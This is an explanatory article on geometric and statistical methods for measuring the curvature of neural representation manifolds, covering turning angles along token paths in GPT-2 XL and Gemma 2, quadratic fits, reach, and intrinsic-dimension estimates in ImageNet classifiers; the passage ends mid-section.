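# Methods for measuring the curvature of neural representation manifolds

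## What curvature means for a set of activations

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word) of a text, is called an activation. When the input changes gradually, the activation usually does too, and the activations for many inputs often form a surface, called the representation manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. This surface may be flat or curved, and researchers measure its curvature with several methods from geometry and statistics.

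Curvature matters because many tools for interpreting networks work with straight directions and flat pieces. A sparse autoencoder, for example, represents each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometric Wall* that a few fixed directions span only a flat subspace, so fitting them to a curved manifold leaves an error that grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance the flat piece has to cover.

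### Activations, manifolds and dimensions

An activation of D numbers is a point in a space with D axes, and D is called the ambient dimension. In the two Gemma 2 language models that Zaher and colleagues studied, D is 2,304 and 3,584. Neuroscientists often use the same picture, with the firing rates of neurons as the numbers. In *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) start with two neurons that respond to the orientation of an edge. Each response rises and falls as a sine wave while the edge rotates. If the waves are a quarter of a cycle apart, the pair of responses traces a circle; other offsets stretch the circle into an ellipse. If d properties vary instead of one, the responses trace a d-dimensional sheet. Some response curves make the loop cross itself, and it is not a manifold at the crossing, because a manifold must look like flat space around each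 of its points. Adding a third neuron can remove the crossing by separating the two strands along a third axis.

The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that high-dimensional data lie on or near such a sheet. *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (Lee, 2023) illustrates it with pictures of a man turning his head. Each picture consists of about 2.8 million numbers, but nearly all the difference between the pictures comes from one number, the angle of the head, so they lie close to a curve.

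There is some direct evidence from language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes curved arrangements of related concepts and reports an experiment that moved activations smoothly between average positions, such as the centre of all "Wednesday" tokens. On tasks like naming a colour or describing a temperature, the output also changed smoothly. This is good evidence that particular concepts have a continuous geometry which the network uses, but much weaker evidence that all the activations of a layer form one smooth surface. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) accordingly assumes smoothness only within neighbourhoods of related meaning.

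The intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent directions in which one can move on the manifold. It is one for the turning head and two for a sheet of paper, even a crumpled one. Analysts usually estimate d from the straight-line distances between an activation and its nearest neighbours. A popular estimator compares the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These tend to be almost equal when d is large, because the volume of a ball then grows very fast with its radius, but they often differ considerably on a curve, where d is one.

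Principal component analysis (PCA) gives a different count, the linear dimension. It subtracts the mean activation, then finds the direction along which the points vary most, the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The linear dimension is the number of directions needed to reach a set share of the total variance, usually 90%. A circle has intrinsic dimension one and linear dimension two, since its variance splits evenly between two axes. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (Grant, Nestler and colleagues, 2022) treats the difference between the intrinsic dimension and that of the smallest flat space containing the manifold as a proxy for nonlinearity. In Kriegeskorte and Wei's example, if each neuron responds to a narrower band of orientations, the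 loop remains one-dimensional but bends more, and its variance spreads over more principal components.

A smooth manifold is nearly flat up close. The tangent space at a point is the flat d-dimensional space that best matches the manifold there, a line for a curve and a plane for a surface. Running PCA on only the point's nearest neighbours and keeping the leading d directions gives an estimate of this space. The remaining D − d directions are normal (perpendicular) to the manifold, and any bending is in these directions.

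### The curvature of a curve and of a surface

The curvature of a curve at a point is one over the radius of the circle that fits the curve best there. A circle of radius 10 has curvature 0.1 everywhere, and a straight line has curvature zero. Curvature is also the angle turned per unit of distance along the curve, because someone who walks a distance s around a circle of radius r turns through s/r radians.

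Activations are separate points, and this definition can be adapted to them in more than one way. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses both the turning angle between successive steps in a sequence of activations and Menger curvature, which is one over the radius of the circle through three successive points. The turning angle depends on the length of the steps as well as the bend of the path. On a circle of radius 10, for example, points 1 unit apart give a turning angle of about 5.7 degrees and points 5 units apart give about 29 degrees, but the Menger curvature is 0.1 in both cases. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the turning angle to consecutive tokens of a text, where the text determines the length of each step.

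For a surface, take the tangent plane at a point as the floor and describe the surface by its height z above that floor. At the point of contact the height and the slope are both zero, so the first terms to survive are quadratic:

z ≈ ½ (L x² + 2M xy + N y²)

Here L, M and N are the second derivatives of the height, and the quadratic expression they make up is the second fundamental form. One can always rotate the x and y axes within the floor so that the mixed term drops out:

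z ≈ ½ (κ₁ x² + κ₂ y²)

The principal curvatures κ₁ and κ₂ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives. They are the largest and smallest curvatures among the curves formed by slicing the surface with planes containing the normal at the point. A sphere of radius r has height (x² + y²)/2r near any of its points, so both principal curvatures equal 1/r. A cylinder of radius r has height x²/2r, so its principal curvatures are 1/r around it and 0 along it. At a saddle, the two have opposite signs.

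Their product is the Gaussian curvature K = κ₁κ₂. It is 1/r² for the sphere, zero for the cylinder and negative for the saddle.

A manifold of activations has many normal directions, with a separate height in each. Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, fit all D − d heights at once. Every height has a d-by-d matrix of second derivatives whose d eigenvalues are principal curvatures, so each point has (D − d) × d of them. They average the absolute values to get the mean absolute principal curvature (MAPC). Because this discards the signs, a bowl and a saddle with equally strong bends receive the same score.

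### Extrinsic and intrinsic curvature

Rolling a flat sheet of paper into a cylinder of radius r changes one of its principal curvatures from 0 to 1/r. The paper doesn't stretch, so distances measured along it stay the same, and the angles of a triangle drawn on it still add up to 180 degrees. *On Explicit Curvature Regularization in Deep Generative Models* (Lee and Park, 2023) uses this example to distinguish extrinsic curvature, which depends on how a surface sits in the space around it, from intrinsic curvature, which depends only on distances measured along the surface. The cylinder has extrinsic curvature but no intrinsic curvature.

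A sphere has both intrinsic and extrinsic curvature. A triangle that runs from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back to the pole has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. Someone on the surface could detect this curvature by measuring distances along it, and even a small part of a sphere can't be flattened without stretching. Gauss proved in 1827 that the product of the principal curvatures, κ₁κ₂, is intrinsic in this sense, although each factor separately is extrinsic. Rolling a flat sheet of paper changes κ₁ but leaves κ₂ at zero, so the product remains zero.

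Lee and Park show how to compute both intrinsic and extrinsic curvature in higher dimensions. Suppose a function f maps d coordinates to points on the manifold, and let J be its Jacobian, the matrix of its first derivatives. The columns of J span the tangent space. The matrix G = JᵀJ is a metric, a rule that converts a small change of coordinates into a length along the manifold. Intrinsic curvature depends only on G and its first and second derivatives. In more than two dimensions, a full description of it requires the Riemann curvature tensor, a large array of numbers. This tensor can be reduced to a single number, the scalar curvature, which equals 2K on a surface. For extrinsic curvature, Lee and Park measure how fast the tangent space rotates as one moves along the manifold.

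A one-dimensional curve has no intrinsic curvature, however much it bends, because straightening it, like pulling a string taut, does not change distances along it. So if the days of the week lie on a circle in activation space, that circle has only extrinsic curvature. A method that measures only intrinsic curvature must return zero for this circle and for any other feature that depends on one variable.

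A surface in ordinary flat space with no extrinsic curvature also has no intrinsic curvature, because intrinsic curvature is computed from products of extrinsic curvatures, which are all zero. This holds only under the ordinary measure of length. An analyst may instead measure a small step between activations by how much it changes the network's output, which is one example of a pullback metric. Zaher and colleagues note that such a change of metric preserves the intrinsic dimension, provided the new metric gives every direction on the manifold a non-zero length. The curvature generally changes. A reported intrinsic curvature therefore means little without the metric used to compute it.

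### Scale and units

Principal curvatures have units of one over length, and activations have no natural unit of length. If every activation in a layer doubles, the best-fitting circles double in radius and the principal curvatures halve. In general, multiplying every activation by c turns z = ½κx² into z = ½(κ/c)x² in the new coordinates, so principal curvatures, and hence MAPC, fall by a factor of c. Gaussian curvature, the product of two principal curvatures, falls by a factor of c². Turning angles, intrinsic and linear dimensions, and the angles between tangent spaces do not change.

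Curvature is hard to compare between layers because the typical size of an activation can differ from one layer to the next. A rise in MAPC may mean that the manifold bends more, or only that it has shrunk. Multiplying a principal curvature by a typical length from the same layer, such as the average distance of its activations from their mean, removes this ambiguity by giving a dimensionless number that doesn't change when the manifold is uniformly rescaled.

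Common ways of rescaling activations before measuring curvature change the manifold's shape as well as its size. Dividing each activation by its own length puts every point on a sphere of radius 1, and a straight line that misses the origin becomes an arc. Whitening, which stretches the axes until the variance is equal in all directions, turns an ellipse into a circle. Zaher and colleagues avoid both operations on the grounds that they distort curvature. They subtract the mean, which only shifts the manifold, and drop the longest and shortest 5% of activations.

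### What a finite sample adds

Curvature is defined at each point of a smooth surface, so a finite set of activations has no curvature of its own. Both Lee and *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold* (2019) emphasise that infinitely many manifolds pass through any finite set of points, some gently curved and others wildly folded. An estimate of curvature therefore always describes the smooth surface that the analyst assumes underlies the points.

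A neighbourhood used to estimate curvature needs to be large enough for the bend to stand out from noise, but small enough that the curvature stays roughly constant. At a distance s from the point of contact, a surface with curvature κ has risen about ½κs² above its tangent plane. If κ = 0.1, the rise at distance 1 is 0.05. Noise that scatters the activations by the same amount would make the surface hard to distinguish from a flat sheet with some thickness. At distance 5 the rise is well above the noise, but the quadratic formula gives 1.25 where a circle of that curvature has risen 1.34, an error of about 7%. On a less regular surface, the curvature may also change over that distance, so the estimate would average over different bends.

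More data help because the same number of neighbours then fits into a smaller region, but how quickly they help depends heavily on the intrinsic dimension. Kaufman and Azencot warn that a picture's nearest neighbours in standard image collections may lie far from it, so they generate artificial neighbours instead. Zaher and colleagues use only real activations. They estimate a tangent space from 50 neighbours and compare neighbourhoods of 30 and 200 in a separate measure of how far points stray from that space, though none of these numbers follows from theory.

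How a neighbourhood is chosen can bias the result. If it contains all points within a fixed straight-line distance, it extends further along the manifold in the directions that curve more, because a curved path is longer than a straight one by the time it reaches that distance. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* describes how this over-represents strongly curved parts of the manifold in the sample.

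### Reach

PCA on a neighbourhood can also find too many directions of variation where the manifold is straight. If a hairpin-shaped curve has two long straight sides 0.2 apart, a ball of radius 0.5 around a point on one side also contains points from the other, so PCA on that ball finds two directions of variation where the manifold has one.

The reach, a quantity introduced by the mathematician Herbert Federer, covers both dangers. It is the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A flat plane has infinite reach, while a sphere's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally close to every point of the surface. The hairpin's reach is at most 0.1, because a point midway between its two sides has a nearest point on each.

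Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold*, prove that for a closed, smooth manifold one of two things always sets the reach: a place where the radius of curvature equals τ, or a bottleneck, meaning two separate parts of the manifold that face each other at a distance of 2τ. *Lower bounds for the reach and applications* (2025) characterises a bottleneck as a straight segment that meets the manifold at right angles at both ends. A formula of Federer's joins the two cases. For points p and q on the manifold, compute

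|q − p|² / (2 × the distance of q from the tangent space at p)

and take the smallest value over all pairs. If q is close to p, its distance from the tangent space is about ½κs², and the ratio comes to 1/κ, the radius of curvature. If q lies straight across a gap from p, the ratio is half the gap.

It follows that no principal curvature can exceed 1/τ. This bound is a poor guide to the manifold's typical curvature, since one tight pinch anywhere sets it. Aamari and colleagues estimate the reach by applying the formula to the sampled points. When the tangent spaces are known exactly, the estimate can never fall below the true reach, because it takes the minimum over fewer pairs of points. A sparse sample therefore tends to make a manifold look less tightly curved or pinched than it is.

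They also show that estimating the reach requires assuming both a minimum reach and a limit on how abruptly the bending changes from place to place, which amounts to a bound on third derivatives. Without the second assumption, a small sharp bend can sit between the sampled points, and the worst-case error stays above a fixed level however many points one collects. Curvature also depends on second derivatives, so estimators of maximum curvature probably have the same problem. Every method below relies on some smoothness assumption of this kind, though it is usually unstated.

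### The methods

Most methods used on activations measure extrinsic quantities, and several measure something related to curvature rather than curvature in the strict sense.

| Method | Input | Result | Extrinsic or intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning angle | Activations in order, such as those for the successive tokens of a sentence | An angle, which depends on step length as well as bending | Extrinsic |
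| Dimension gap | An unordered set of activations | Linear dimension compared with intrinsic dimension | Extrinsic, and an indirect sign of curvature |
| Quadratic surface fit | A point, its neighbours and an estimate of d | Principal curvatures and their mean absolute value (MAPC), in units of one over length | Extrinsic; intrinsic curvature follows by further calculation |
| Tangent variation | The estimated tangent spaces of neighbouring points | Average disagreement between them, from 0 (same) to 1 (perpendicular) | Extrinsic |
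| Local PCA residual | A point, its neighbours and an estimate of d | Share of the neighbourhood's variance outside the tangent space, from 0 to 1 | Extrinsic |
| Pullback metric | The Jacobian of a network's map at chosen points | Lengths and, after further differentiation, curvature | Intrinsic, relative to the chosen metric |
| Fitted curve or surface | Activations labelled with a known variable, such as an angle | A differentiable curve or surface, from which curvatures follow | Extrinsic for a curve; either for a surface |

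## Turning angles along sentences in GPT-2 XL and Gemma 2

A sentence gives its activations a fixed order, one per token, so an analyst can join them into a path and measure how sharply the path turns. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be one layer's activations for the n tokens. Each step of the path is the difference between two neighbours,

uₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ

and the turning angle between two successive steps is

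θₖ = arccos( uₖ · uₖ₊₁ / (|uₖ| |uₖ₊₁|) )

A step that continues in the direction of the previous one gives an angle of 0 degrees, a perpendicular step gives 90, and a step straight back gives 180. A sentence of n tokens has n − 2 of these angles, and their average is the sentence's curvature in that layer. The calculation works on a single sentence and doesn't require nearest neighbours, an estimate of the intrinsic dimension or a fitted surface.

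The measure comes from vision science. Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli, in *Perceptual straightening of natural videos* (2019), proposed that the visual system turns the frames of a video into a straighter path, because the next point on a straight path is easy to extrapolate. They had no activations to work with, only people. So they asked observers to pick out the odd image in a set, converted the success rate into a perceptual distance between two frames, and worked out the angles from the distances. (Three distances fix a triangle, and so fix the turn at its middle point.)

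### The 2023 results on GPT-2 XL

Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, applied the method to the tokens of a sentence instead of the frames of a video. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,600-dimensional activations. They ran it on 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words from the Universal Dependencies corpus, which draws on books, newspapers and web pages.

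The average angle fell from the first layer to the middle layers, by about 8 degrees according to Hosseini and Fedorenko's conference poster. It then stayed level for some sentences and rose again for others. An untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights showed no systematic change, so the architecture alone does not produce the drop. The drop also appeared in trained, but not untrained, versions of OPT, Pythia and the recurrent network RWKV.

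Several results linked the drop in angle to prediction. Among five models with 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters, the larger ones had larger drops. A smaller GPT-2 clearly straightened sentences when trained on 100 million words, but barely did when trained on one million. When GPT-2 XL continued 5,815 sentences from their first three tokens, its continuations were straighter than the human ones from about layer 7 onwards. Sentences with less predictable words also had somewhat larger angles in the middle layers. Hosseini and Fedorenko concluded that the model may predict the next word partly by extrapolating along a straightened path.

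Most of their plots show changes from the first layer, not the size of the angles themselves. The supplement gives absolute values of roughly 105 to 120 degrees, with the highest at the input. It also reports an average angle of 119.99 degrees for 8,408 artificial "sentences" whose points were drawn independently from a normal distribution in 1,600 dimensions. In the first layer, the path through a real sentence therefore turns as sharply as a path through points with no order, and in the middle layers it turns only slightly less.

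### Why unrelated points give 120 degrees

Suppose each activation is a point on a smooth path, with step length s and turning angle t, plus an independent displacement with variance v in each of the D coordinates. A language model is deterministic, so "noise" here means the part of an activation that is unrelated to the neighbouring tokens. The obvious candidate is the identity of the word itself.

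Write eₖ for the displacement of token k. Its squared length is about Dv, because it is a sum of D squares that each average v. Displacements of different tokens are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the path when D is large, so their dot products are small enough to ignore. Two successive observed steps are

uₖ + eₖ₊₁ − eₖ  and  uₖ₊₁ + eₖ₊₂ − eₖ₊₁

The middle displacement, eₖ₊₁, appears in both with opposite signs. If it pushes the middle point to one side, the path has to go out to that side and come back. Multiplying out, the dot product of the two steps is about s² cos t − Dv, and each step has a squared length of about s² + 2Dv. The observed angle θ therefore satisfies

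cos θ ≈ (s² cos t − Dv) / (s² + 2Dv)

Without noise this gives θ = t. When the noise dominates, the fraction tends to −1/2, the cosine of 120 degrees. This is because unrelated points in a high-dimensional space are all about the same distance apart, so any three of them form a roughly equilateral triangle. Its interior angles are about 60 degrees, so a path along two of its sides turns by about 120 degrees.

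Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, found that noise increased turning angles in a real network. They measured the angles for 12 short videos in a range of vision models, one of which adds random noise after an early stage built to resemble the visual cortex. In that model, the path became straighter until the noise was added, and then its angles jumped far above those of the raw pixels. Setting the noise to zero removed only part of this jump.

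In a random walk, each step takes a direction independent of the last, so successive steps are perpendicular on average and the turning angle is 90 degrees. A sentence at 112 degrees looks straightened compared with unrelated points, but unusually crooked compared with a random walk.

Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, followed a single word from layer to layer and compared its path with random walks that had the same step lengths. In the base version of BERT, an older language model, 45 of 1,100 angles fell outside the range from 80 to 100 degrees, compared with practically none in the random walks. The layers therefore do not act in random directions, although about 96% of the turns were still within 10 degrees of perpendicular. For paths across layers, 90 degrees is a sensible baseline because each layer adds its output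 to the sum of the earlier ones. Tokens do not accumulate like this, so 120 degrees is the better baseline for paths along a sentence.

### What angles above 90 degrees rule out

Points spaced closely along a smooth curve have turning angles near zero. An average above 90 degrees means that a typical step partly reverses the previous one. If all steps have length ℓ, the distance between activations two tokens apart is 2ℓ cos(θ/2), where θ is the turning angle. This distance is 2ℓ on a straight path and ℓ at 120 degrees. At 112 degrees, about the level that GPT-2 XL reaches after its 8-degree drop, two steps end only 12% further from the starting point than one step does.

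Successive tokens are therefore not dense samples of a smooth curve in these layers, and the average angle does not estimate any manifold's curvature. The activations may still lie on a smooth manifold, since consecutive words can be on distant parts of it. Testing for a smooth manifold requires activations close together in activation space rather than in a sentence, as in the local PCA that researchers have also applied to GPT-2 XL.

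Could there be a straight path underneath? The formula allows it. With t = 0, an observed angle of 112 degrees requires Dv to be about 5.5 times s², which makes each token's own displacement about 2.3 times as long as the underlying step. But the same angle can arise with no underlying path at all. Let s be zero, and let the displacements of neighbouring tokens have correlation ρ in each coordinate, those of tokens two apart ρ², and so on. The terms that dropped out before now contribute, and the result is

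cos θ ≈ −(1 − ρ)/2

Uncorrelated tokens give an angle of 120 degrees, as before, and a correlation of only 0.25 between neighbouring tokens lowers it to 112 degrees. The whole drop in GPT-2 XL could therefore come from the activations of neighbouring tokens becoming a little more alike in the middle layers.

A transformer could plausibly do this, because its attention mechanism copies information between tokens. Hosseini and Fedorenko found that disabling part of the attention mechanism in an early layer weakened the straightening. They report on their poster that replacing a feed-forward block, which handles each token separately, did not. They also acknowledge that slowly changing context might make paths straighter indirectly. The comparison with an untrained model does not distinguish a hidden straight path from growing similarity, since training could produce either.

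A more specific problem for the extrapolation hypothesis is that repeating the last step predicts the next activation less accurately than assuming no change. For steps of length ℓ and a turning angle θ, repeating the last step gives an error of 2ℓ sin(θ/2), or 1.66ℓ at 112 degrees, while assuming no change gives an error of ℓ. Repeating the last step is more accurate only when the angle is below 60 degrees, and the average angle is well above that in every layer of GPT-2 XL. An average over all 1,600 coordinates can't show whether the model extrapolates within a few directions that the other coordinates obscure, or over longer stretches of text.

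Neuroscientists have dealt with noise more carefully because their recordings are too noisy to ignore it. In *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021) recorded up to a few dozen neurons at a time in anaesthetised macaques. For each recording, they simulated a population with the same noise and an underlying path exactly as curved as the video's pixel path, then subtracted the simulated curvature estimate from the real one. In one six-frame clip, the pixel path had an average angle of 83 degrees and the neural path 19, and the corrected difference was −69 degrees. The median over 127 recordings was only −9.9 degrees. A similar control for a language model would simulate tokens with realistic word-specific displacements around a path of known curvature. The comparison with unrelated normal points is only a partial control because those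 points don't follow a path.

The measured angle depends heavily on the choice of coordinates. For the same clip, the pixel path's angle fell from 83 degrees to 34 when Hénaff, Bai and colleagues kept only the two leading principal components. Dropping components removes turns along with noise, so a small angle in a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence that the full path is straight.

### Step length and Menger curvature

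The turning angle depends on step length even on a perfectly clean curve. For points a straight-line distance s apart on a circle of radius r, the exact relation is s = 2r sin(t/2). For small angles sin(t/2) is close to t/2, and since κ = 1/r,

t ≈ κs

The same rule holds over short distances on any smooth curve, so doubling the number of points along it halves the average angle.

Menger curvature, one over the radius of the circle through three successive points, removes this dependence. If the two steps have lengths a and b, the outer points are a distance c apart and the triangle has area A, it equals

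4A / (abc)

For two steps of equal length s, this becomes 2 sin(θ/2)/s. On a smooth curve, θ is about κs, so the expression is approximately κ regardless of the spacing.

Noise distorts both measures, and closer spacing makes the distortion worse. For example, on a circle of radius 10 in a 1,600-dimensional space, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 in each coordinate displaces a point by about 0.4 in total. With these numbers, the formulas give the following typical values.

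| Distance between points | Angle without noise | Angle with noise | Menger curvature without noise | Menger curvature with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29° | 31° | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 5.7° | 51° | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.1° | 109° | 0.10 | 2.7 |

Once the steps between points are shorter than the noise displacements, the turning angle approaches 120 degrees and the Menger curvature reflects the size of the noise rather than that of the circle. Collecting points more densely therefore does not fix the problem unless the noise also shrinks.

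With video, one can at least vary the spacing between frames. Hénaff, Bai and colleagues added five intermediate frames to each six-frame clip and found that the pixel angles at the two frame rates correlated at 0.91. Strongly curved clips therefore stayed strongly curved relative to the others, but the correlation doesn't show whether the angles roughly halved, as they would on a smooth curve.

Text cannot be sampled more finely, because there is nothing halfway between two words. The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, fixes the spacing. A tokeniser that splits long words into more pieces produces a different path from the same sentence, so comparing average angles between models with different tokenisers is risky. Comparing layers within one model avoids this problem, though step lengths can still differ from layer to layer.

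### Grid walks in Gemma 2 27B

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) applied both measures, and two others, to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to test whether the path straightens as the model learns a pattern from its context. The main task used a random walk on a 6-by-6 grid, with a random common word such as "apple" or "car" assigned to each square. The model received only the words along the walk, up to 1,024 of them.

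The researchers then measured the path through five-word test walks. Each walk was legal, but no four-word piece of it had occurred in the context. The test walk came within the first 64 tokens in the short-context condition, and within the last 64 tokens of a full context in the long-context condition. With the long context, the model scored words on adjacent squares clearly higher than other words, so it had learned the layout.

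Besides the turning angle and Menger curvature, the study calculated two quantities from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal components of each short path. The effective dimension is (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), which equals m when m directions share the variance equally. Elongation is 1 − λ₂/λ₁ and approaches 1 when the points lie along a single line. All four measures shifted toward a straighter or thinner path in layers 15 to 25. The effect sizes below are Cohen's d, the difference between the two conditions' averages divided by the typical spread within a condition.

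| Measure | Change from short to long context | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Turning angle | Fell | 0.75 |
| Menger curvature | Fell | 1.39 |
| Effective dimension | Fell | 1.37 |
| Elongation | Rose | 0.93 |

These effects are large by the usual conventions, but they are not four independent pieces of evidence. Menger curvature normally depends on step length as well as turning angle, but the researchers rescaled every step to length 1 before computing it. With s = 1, the formula above reduces to 2 sin(θ/2), which depends only on the turning angle.

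The two effect sizes differ by almost a factor of two, which is odd because 2 sin(θ/2) is nearly linear between 90 and 130 degrees, and a linear conversion leaves Cohen's d unchanged. A few near-reversals could explain the gap, because they would add a lot of spread to the average angle and less to the average sine. The computation may also have differed from the published formula. The paper describes its scale as running from 0 for random to 2 for collinear, but the formula gives 0 for a straight path, about 1.73 for unrelated points and 2 for a complete reversal.

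Effective dimension and elongation contain separate information, but they describe the cloud of points rather than the path, so shuffling the order of the tokens doesn't change them. For example, a path that jumps back and forth between the two ends of a line has an effective dimension of 1 and an elongation of 1, the straightest possible values, but its turning angle is 180 degrees.

Most of these changes can be explained without any tendency to straighten, if the activations come to copy the layout of the grid once there is enough context. A random walker in the middle of a grid goes forward, back, left or right with equal probability, so the turning angles are 0, 180, 90 and 90 degrees. They average 90 degrees, and a little more near the edges. If the words start out unrelated, the average angle is about 120 degrees, so arranging them as on the grid lowers it by up to 30 degrees, although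 the walk is still random. This arrangement also reduces the effective dimension to two at most. The study's plots support this explanation. As the context grew, the average activations of the 36 words rearranged in the middle and late layers, and the late layer shown came closest to the grid.

The study also found a correlation of 0.99 between straightening and the scores of adjacent words. But this correlation is based on averages at five context lengths, from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and any two quantities that grow steadily with context will correlate strongly over those five points.

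A harder version of the task gave better evidence that the change reflects learned structure and not just familiar word pairs. Each square of a 4-by-4 grid had four words with related meanings, and one of them, chosen at random, appeared on each visit. The researchers withheld some word-to-word transitions from the context. The path through these unseen transitions still straightened with long context (effect size 0.6).

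Question-and-answer tasks did not follow this pattern. In a task that gave a country and asked for its capital, the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became steadily straighter with more examples. The path through the question became less straight after the first example, and the path through the answer did not change. This was true even though the researchers analysed only sequences that the model completed correctly. With riddles, the answer path was less straight after eight examples than after none. The model can therefore learn a task from its context without any straightening where it produces the answer, so a falling angle is at best a sign of some kinds of learning.

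### Angles for individual words

Averaging over a sentence hides where the turns occur. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, measured curvature at each word in the last layer of the language model Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations of a word's tokens, rescaled every coordinate to equal variance within a story, and used 1 − cos θ in place of the angle, so that perpendicular steps score 1 and unrelated points 1.5. The path was straightest at the last word of a sentence. Merging tokens could contribute to this, because it also averages the activation of a full stop into the word before it. Rescaling also changes the angles, because it gives coordinates with low variance as much weight as those with high variance.

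*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same angle but averaged it over the three most recent turns, which involve five activations ending at the current token. It used this average to predict the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as the entropy of its predicted probabilities. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, the correlation peaked at about 0.15, so the average angle accounted for about 2% of the variation in uncertainty.

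The researchers then shifted single activations slightly and measured how the angle and the uncertainty changed. When they shifted activations along the directions in which the text's own path had been moving, a larger angle reliably went with more uncertainty. They found no reliable relation when they used random directions or the main directions of variation across all texts. The turning angle weights all of these directions equally, which may be one reason it predicts so little by itself.

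## The gap between local and global dimension in image classifiers

Turning angles require activations in a meaningful order, which unrelated photographs don't have. For these, one can look for signs of curvature by comparing the intrinsic dimension (ID) with the linear dimension (PC-ID), which is the number of principal components needed to explain a set share of the variance, here the usual 90%. A PC-ID far above the ID suggests that the manifold is curved.

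If a connected, smooth d-dimensional manifold has the same tangent space everywhere, it lies inside one flat d-dimensional space, and PCA needs at most d components to describe it. A manifold that needs more than d components must therefore have different tangent spaces in different places. This holds only if the activations form one connected, smooth manifold and the estimate of d is right. The inference also works in only one direction, since a manifold can be curved without having a gap between its local and global dimension.

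### TwoNN and the circle

The usual estimator of the ID is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced. For each point, let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let μ = r₂/r₁. Suppose that the points are scattered at random with constant density out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball m times smaller in radius has a volume m^d times smaller, so μ exceeds m with probability m^(−d). The density has dropped out. The expected fraction of points with a ratio below μ is

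F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

which rearranges to

−log(1 − F(μ)) = d log μ

The right-hand side is a straight line in log μ with slope d, so the procedure is:

1. Compute μ for every point.
2. Sort the N values, and assign F = i/N to the i-th smallest.
3. Discard the largest 10% of the values, which can make the fit unstable.
4. Plot −log(1 − F) against log μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated ID.

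Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube. Discarding the largest ratios mattered most for a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, where it raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

For random points on a circle, the method gives an ID of about 1, against a PC-ID of 2. The extra component comes entirely from the circle's bending away from its tangent line. (The points do have to be random. On an evenly spaced circle both neighbours are equally far away, every ratio is 1, and the estimate is infinite.)

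### The 2019 results on ImageNet classifiers

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied both counts to 14 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs: AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five of ResNet. To see how intrinsic dimension changed with depth, they estimated it separately for seven image categories, mostly dog breeds, using 500 images from each. In VGG and ResNet, the average intrinsic dimension rose to between 100 and 120 about a third of the way through the network, then fell steadily.

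"Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks" measured the intrinsic dimension (ID) of the last hidden layer using 2,000 images from all the categories. The ID ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, although these layers have 512 to 4,096 coordinates. Networks with a lower ID made fewer errors on new images (correlation 0.94). This relation did not hold across 50 training runs of one VGG-16 architecture on a smaller dataset.

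The PC-ID was one or two orders of magnitude larger than the ID. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the PC-ID was about 200 and the ID about 18. The variances of the principal components declined smoothly, with no natural cut-off. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, found a similar ID, 19, for a 512-dimensional ResNet representation. They then trained a second network to compress the 512 numbers into 19. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories fell from 83.4% to 77.0%, so the 19 numbers hold most of the useful information but not all of it.

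Ansuini and colleagues tested whether TwoNN was underestimating the ID. They generated random points from a normal distribution with the same covariances as the VGG-16 activations, which gave a flat cloud with the same PC-ID. The cloud's estimated ID was far higher than that of the real activations and kept growing with the number of points, while the estimate for the activations stayed low and stable. They concluded that the activations lie on curved manifolds, and that networks make categories easy to separate by reducing the ID, not by flattening the data.

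This control is the best part of the argument. It shows that the activations have structure that their covariances don't capture, but that structure need not be curvature.

### Flat data with a gap

A set of 200 small flat patches, each 18-dimensional and with their centres all equally far apart, would have nearly the same local dimension and PC-ID as VGG-16 without any curvature. Near any point, the activations vary in 18 directions. Most of the overall variance lies between the centres, which spread equally over 199 directions, so the PC-ID is 180.

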